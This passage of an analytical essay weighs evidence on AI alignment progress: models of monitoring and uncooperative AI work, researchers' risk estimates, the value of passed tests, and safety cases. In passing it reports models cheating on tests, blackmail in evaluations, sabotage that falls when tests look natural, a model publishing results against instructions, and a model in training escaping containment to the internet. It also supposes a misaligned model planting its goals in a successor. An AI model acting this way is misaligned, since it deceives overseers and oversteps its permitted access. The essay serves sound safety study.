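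On the central estimates, u, the uncooperative share of AI work, starts at 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent. It settles there because the equations then produce the same share again. Of every 100 units of AI work, 75 are cooperative but leak 4.7 units of potential uncooperative work. The other 25 reproduce themselves, which brings potential uncooperative work to 29.7 units. By this stage evasion has reduced coverage to about 19 percent, so fixes catch 5.6 of those units and 24 get through. Filters discard most of what the fixes catch, leaving about 96 units of work in total, and 24 out of 96 is 25 percent.

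The rise is gradual, and no single handover to AI decides the outcome. AI labour matches human labour after about a year, and u crosses 10 percent, EleutherAI's threshold for high risk, roughly 1.4 years later.

The next table shows where the share of uncooperative work settles if one or two assumptions change. The row for doubling both monitoring and fixing comes from solving the model's equations, and the others follow EleutherAI's results.

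| Change from the central estimate | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Half the leakage | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 30% less effectively | About 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Fixes six times as fast | Just under 10% |
| Fixes as fast as anyone could make them | 8% |
| Twice the monitoring and fixes twice as fast | 8% |

Faster fixing has sharply diminishing returns because developers can fix only the problems they have noticed. Even instant fixes would just raise the share of noticed problems that get fixed from 56 to 100 percent. Monitoring and fixing work better together, so a funder gets a better result by doubling both than by tripling monitoring alone. EleutherAI concludes that the world is investing far too little in safety.

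No budget in this model brings u to zero, because cooperative work keeps leaking. EleutherAI acknowledges that the model doesn't easily represent an alignment breakthrough. A breakthrough could appear as a sudden fall in leakage to nearly zero, but past spending on monitoring and fixing is no guide to what that would cost.

Leakage could also rise. EleutherAI sets it at 90 percent to represent *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes badly misaligned within months. Monitoring and fixing must then both become 30 times as effective to hold u just above 10 percent. At that level, by the model's equations, filters would discard about 60 percent of the new work.

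### How far to trust the 25 percent

The figure estimates how much AI work is uncooperative, and no formula converts it into a chance of catastrophe. EleutherAI describes the 10 percent line as somewhat arbitrary and says that the model becomes unreliable above it. The model omits the possibilities that a large uncooperative group might attack the cooperative one instead of merely hiding, and that alarmed developers might move resources into safety.

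Its greatest weakness is probably how it counts misbehaviour. EleutherAI takes deception and sabotage rates of a few percent, mostly from OpenAI's monitoring and Google DeepMind's tests, and treats all of it as the kind that passes itself on to later AI, although most misbehaviour today does not. If only a tenth of it ever does, u settles at about 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent.

Other numbers have little evidence behind them. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative work reproduces exactly as well as cooperative work, and that AI is twice as good at evading monitors as at building them, though it acknowledges that the second figure could be ten times. It holds leakage constant, although more ambitious AI might leak more. It also assumes that fixes never affect cooperative work by mistake, which makes safety look easier than it is. It defines "uncooperative" work as whatever sufficiently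 mature later audits would flag.

When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random, 35 percent of the simulated worlds ended well. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter most, namely leakage and self-reproduction, than for predicting the outcome.

### Researchers who think it looks solvable

Jan Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Leike was nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) lied and cheated on programming tests. He was reassured when misbehaviour in audits fell later that year, especially because simple measures were often enough. For example, Anthropic added some training data and rewards aimed at one family of failures, which included blackmail, and the rate of those failures in tests fell to almost zero.

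Leike expects many current methods to fail in the same way once people can no longer understand what models do. Anthropic's team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to do and hard to grade, and made little progress.

Leike's optimism rests on the Superalignment team's original plan to build an AI that can do alignment research as well as people can. Researchers could check its work because it is in their own field. Leike argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, such an AI could too. That condition matters because the plan would speed up research without changing q.

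A commenter also argued that human science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same one. If they do, asking models to replicate important results, as Leike suggests, would give false confidence.

Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who left a safety job, goes further in the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, arguing that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure because AI improves smoothly and no single new model is likely to gain decisive power. On this view, an aligned model can supervise the training of a slightly better one, which can supervise the next.

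### Researchers who think it remains hard

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger agrees that current models are quite well aligned but disputes how much this proves. He argues that developers have met only easy versions of the hard problems. They can still check a model's work directly, and the misaligned models they have found so far mostly revealed their misalignment, often by writing down their bad intentions.

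Early in 2024, Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that training AI to predict text would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, an estimate since lowered to between 1 and 5 percent. Hubinger worries most about rewarding AI for long-term results in the real world, such as running a profitable business, which could teach it to seek money and influence and to hide its aims. In 2024 Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20 to 25 percent. Developers have done little training of this kind so far, so good results from today's models are weak evidence about its risks.

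Hubinger also doubts that developers can always learn from failure. If they use a misaligned model to design its successor, the model could quietly make the successor share its goals instead of seizing power itself. Hubinger sees having each model supervise the next as the main hope, but expects this to get harder at each step because the gap between successive models keeps growing. Another commenter disputed that the gap is growing, noting that it has stayed roughly constant on some common measures.

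The dispute over the gaps matters because small risks compound along a chain of models. If each model has a 99 percent chance of aligning the next, a chain of twenty steps succeeds 82 percent of the time and a chain of a hundred steps only 37 percent. But if the chance of failure starts at 1 percent and halves with each step, even an endless chain succeeds 98 percent of the time. Garriga-Alonso's argument holds only if the risk per step keeps falling or the chain is short, because otherwise new risks keep accumulating and there is no end state.

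Hubinger puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent for each of these routes, so he does not claim that alignment is impossible. Most of the researchers Transformer quotes also argue about how hard alignment is and whether people will try hard enough. Amodei, for instance, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. Even a millionfold reduction would require halving the hazard about 20 times. In Gan's scenario, that would take more than 13 years of research with the usual 5 percent of a lab's compute, or about five years with all of it.

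## Whether a solution would be recognised

Somebody has to judge whether an alignment method works, and that judgment can be wrong. AI developers have to rely on tests, audits and arguments, because they can't have a computer check a method the way mathematicians can with a finished proof. A false solution is an alignment method that passes the available tests but fails when people depend on it. Most models of alignment progress leave out this possibility by assuming that everyone knows when researchers have solved the problem. In the race between a solution and a catastrophe, for example, the danger ends on the day the solution arrives.

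### Why tests can mislead

Researchers can test only the systems they have. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the leading companies' alignment plans could work. But all the evidence for them comes from AI that is still below human level in important ways. Irving expects a "phase shift" once models surpass the people who supervise them, and nobody has data from beyond that point.

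The worry comes partly from Irving's work around 2022 on a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may carry good behaviour over to new situations more reliably, but thinks companies count on this too much.

Test conditions also differ from real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one case it published its results on a public site, although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added safeguards. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the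 safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. However, the replay covered only known failures, so it is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

A capable system may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. EleutherAI cites audits in which Google DeepMind's Gemini models sabotaged about 2 to 3 percent of simulated coding and research tasks, but only a fraction of 1 percent when the scenarios were more natural. The less realistic tests may have produced the higher rate because they included deliberate temptations to misbehave. If a system behaved well only during tests, the measured rate would instead be too low. A rate measured in one setting can therefore be several times higher or lower than the rate in another.

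Engineers usually deal with such errors by trial and error. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that this may not be possible for alignment, because losing control of AI more intelligent than people would be irreversible. Irving contrasts this with capability research, where a failed experiment produces a weak model and developers try again. OpenAI's experience shows that developers can learn from small failures if they limit and monitor a model's use, but this is enough only if the first serious failure is also small enough to contain.

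### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a developer gives a new system a 30 percent chance of being aligned in the looser sense. Aligned systems pass the available test 95 percent of the time, and misaligned ones pass 20 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are aligned, and 285 of those pass. Of the 700 misaligned systems, 140 pass. Aligned systems therefore make up 285 of the 425 that pass, so a pass raises the chance that a system is aligned from 30 to 67 percent.

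A third of the systems that pass are still misaligned. A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, since only 15 of the 575 systems that fail (2.6 percent) are aligned.

The value of a pass depends mainly on how often misaligned systems pass too:

| Chance that a misaligned system passes | Chance of alignment after one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 99% |
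| 10% | 80% | 97% |
| 20% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 45% | 61% |
| 80% | 34% | 38% |
| 95% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the test provides no information. If more capable AI is better at appearing aligned, a test that was useful for one generation of models could move to a lower row for the next, even if nobody changes the test. Nobody can tell from the test results which row applies, because that would require knowing which of the systems that passed were misaligned.

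The last column also depends on the tests being independent. If a second test misses the same problems as the first, the same 140 misaligned systems pass again, and the second pass gives no further evidence that a system is aligned.

### More research and more false solutions

Suppose researchers try 20 alignment methods, none of which works, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the tests anyway. The chance that all 20 fail the tests is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one is mistaken for a solution is 64 percent. A larger budget that paid for 40 such methods would raise that chance to 87 percent.

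More research also produces more real solutions. Suppose one method in 100 works, and 95 percent of working methods and 5 percent of the others pass the test. Out of 10,000 methods, 95 real solutions and 495 false ones pass, so a method that passes has a 16 percent chance of being real. Trying twice as many methods doubles both numbers and leaves that chance unchanged. A stricter test that only 0.5 percent of the failed methods pass would raise it to 66 percent.

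False solutions can greatly reduce the benefit of faster research. In the earlier race, a solution arrived at 4 percent a year and a catastrophe at 2 percent, so the solution came first 67 percent of the time. Now suppose false solutions also arrive at 4 percent a year, developers adopt the first method that passes their tests, and adopting a false one leads to catastrophe. The real solution then comes first only 40 percent of the time.

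Doubling the speed of research doubles the rate of both real and false solutions, so the chance of success rises only from 40 to 44 percent. Even much faster research could not raise it above 50 percent. Without false solutions, the same doubling would raise the chance from 67 to 80 percent. Halving the rate of false solutions would raise the chance from 40 to 50 percent at the original research speed. These rates are invented, and the assumption that a false solution always ends in catastrophe is harsh, since developers might discover the mistake in time. But the example shows why a funder might prefer better tests to more candidate methods.

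The 64 percent figure assumes that the methods pass or fail independently. If all 20 share one weakness, and the test either detects it in all of them or in none, the chance of any false solution could be as low as 5 percent. But if the test missed it, all 20 would pass, and researchers might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Automated research produces many more methods. Chen and colleagues' AI agents, for example, proposed 1,601. If 1,600 ineffective methods each had a 5 percent chance of passing a test, about 80 would pass. A second, independent test that the agents had never seen, with the same pass rate, would cut that to about four.

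### Catastrophes that survive an ideal test

A better test may not be enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study tests far stronger than any that developers have. In their model, people and the AI each assign a value to every possible state of the world. Training guarantees that the two sets of values are similar in some precise way across all possible states, not just in the cases that researchers have examined.

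The AI then steers the world towards the states it values most, and reaches them more reliably as it becomes more powerful. Cross and colleagues call its values catastrophic if the expected outcome approaches the worst possible one for people as the AI's power grows without limit.

In their simplest version, training limits the share of states on which the AI and people disagree. One example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches and two trains are approaching:

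| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

In an example with four outcomes, the AI agrees with people about three of them but causes a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, the guarantee rules out catastrophic values only when it allows no disagreement. Twenty switches have about a million possible settings, and agreement on all but one of them would not be enough to rule out catastrophic values.

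The requirement is looser if people consider some outcomes perfect. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes of varying value and 100 of them are perfect. The AI must disagree with people about at least 101 outcomes before its values count as catastrophic. This offers limited reassurance, because values count as catastrophic only if they lead to the worst outcome however the AI pursues them. An AI that rated a single disaster as highly as the 100 perfect outcomes would not meet this definition, but it might still choose the disaster.

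When outcomes vary continuously, like the positions of objects in a room, no guarantee of this type is strict enough. Researchers could require that the AI's values differ noticeably from people's in fewer than one case in a billion. An AI could meet that requirement and still value the worst outcome most, as long as it disagreed with people only in a small enough region around that outcome.

The last version guarantees that the AI cares about everything people care about and always prefers more of each. But the AI can still trade one good thing for another at the wrong rate. In the paper's example, an AI running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it might serve as many cheap meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

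The damage depends on how wrong the trade-off is and which combinations of meals and satisfaction are possible. Suppose the best possible combinations form a quarter circle, and people give satisfaction twice the weight of meals. An AI with the weights reversed achieves 80 percent of the best possible value, while one that cares almost entirely about meals achieves only 45 percent. Cross and colleagues find that total catastrophe is possible in this version only if the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

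These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the tests, not that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues concede this, and expect the most natural values that meet a strict guarantee to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each set of values, which their model leaves out.

The theorems also describe an AI with unlimited power to get what it values most. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that push less hard for the single best outcome, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top share of its options. If that share were the top 1 percent of a million switch settings, it would choose the one disastrous setting about once in 10,000 tries. A method that is safe for an AI of limited power may therefore fail for a stronger one that scores the same on the test.

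### Later audits of older models

Developers can learn how much their tests missed by applying newer tests to older models, a method called a retrospective audit. Anthropic's reports on its models include scores for misaligned behaviour from Petri, an automated auditing tool, and newer reports rescore some older models with newer versions of Petri. EleutherAI followed individual models from one report to the next and found that their scores tended to get worse. The models had not changed, so the earlier audits had apparently missed some of their misbehaviour.

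This evidence is suggestive at best. EleutherAI had AI models read the scores off bar charts, with a possible error of 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The AI that judges the behaviour also changed with each report, so a stricter judge could explain part of the rise. Newer versions of Petri may include situations that the older models never faced in real use.

The finding is compatible with the fall in misbehaviour during 2025. When Anthropic scores several models with the same version of the audit, the newer ones generally do better. EleutherAI estimates that the part of the score above the lowest possible value halves about every four months. Developers are evidently fixing many of the problems they know about, but the results for the rescored models suggest that there were others they did not know about.

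A series of retrospective audits could eventually be used to estimate how much misbehaviour remains undetected. Suppose four successive audits of one model find misbehaviour in 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 percent of tasks. Each audit adds half as much as the one before, so the total approaches 4 percent, and the first audit caught about half of it. Nobody can make that estimate yet, because the scores in Anthropic's reports are still rising. Even if the scores levelled off, the reason could be that auditors had run out of ideas.

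The main drawback of retrospective audits is that they come too late to inform the original decision to deploy a model. EleutherAI suggests using older models, whose faults people understand better, to help build new ones. It also recommends that developers preserve old models, their tests and a representative sample of the work they did, since auditors cannot repeat a test in a setting that no longer exists.

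A good record still leaves a lot of doubt. In EleutherAI's simulations, 35 percent of all worlds ended well. The share was 60 percent among worlds where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today by the time AI did as much development work as people, and 29 percent among worlds where it had risen. Every world that ended well also had a counterpart that ended badly, and observed misbehaviour in the two stayed within two percentage points. EleutherAI therefore concludes that a clean record can never certify safety.

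### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a test score, it has to show why the evidence supports the conclusion, including why good test results should carry over to real use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability.

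A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), explains that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, this rule stops the run 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under a majority vote. The advantage is smaller if all three share assumptions or a wish to meet a deadline.

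In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach from training to release. A model moves from research to internal use by staff, and then to public release. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move, and may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI's argument for safety relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because the company does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The argument depends more on alignment when staff or customers use the model outside containment. A safety case can therefore succeed before anyone has solved alignment, but the weakest part of the evidence matters more as more people use the model.

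OpenAI also combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can still work. In September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite its containment. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

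Layers provide much less protection if they tend to fail together. Suppose there are four and each misses a dangerous action 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. But if a common weakness defeats all four 1 percent of the time, about one in 100 gets through. A safety case has to give reasons for ruling out such weaknesses, which are hard to find by testing each layer separately. This difficulty is the strongest support for Westover's objection that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a dangerously capable model.

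### Deciding on an estimate of the risk

For many decisions, a developer or regulator needs a well-supported estimate of the risk rather than proof that alignment is solved. They can then compare that estimate with the risk people are prepared to tolerate. In the earlier testing example, four independent passes would raise the chance that a system is aligned from 30 to 99.5 percent. Someone willing to accept a 1 percent chance of misalignment could act on that result.

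Under the AI Futures Project's safety-case regime, several assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk over a coming period. The regulator would then compare a weighted average of their estimates with the limit. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because checking afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests evidence that such estimates could use. Alignment may be easier than people feared if the methods that reduce deception and cheating keep working as models grow, and harder if they stop working. The proposal is for an AGI project run by the US government, which must present a safety case at formal checkpoints before continuing. A team separate from the people managing the risks would quantify them, and leaders would remain willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly.

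These numbers are largely judgments, so they depend on who is asked. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.5, 1 and 10 percent. The average is 3.8 percent, well above the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent. If the company persuades the regulator to drop the third assessor, the average falls to 0.75 percent and the company can continue. Nothing about the AI has changed, and the excluded assessor may have been the only one who was right.

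The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their AI safe, and warns that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Bias would be hard to prove because each decision would depend on someone's judgment. A badly run assessment process could also displace rules that are harder to manipulate.

Some protections against pressure on assessors already exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on cooling-off periods, disclosing conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. These rules can protect an honest assessor, but they cannot supply evidence about systems more capable than today's.

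A regulator that does not trust the estimates could instead limit the compute that companies use for capability research. Auditors can check compute use without judging whether alignment is solved, and the same limit can apply to every company. But such a limit slows safe work as well as dangerous work, and does not reward a company for choosing a safer design.
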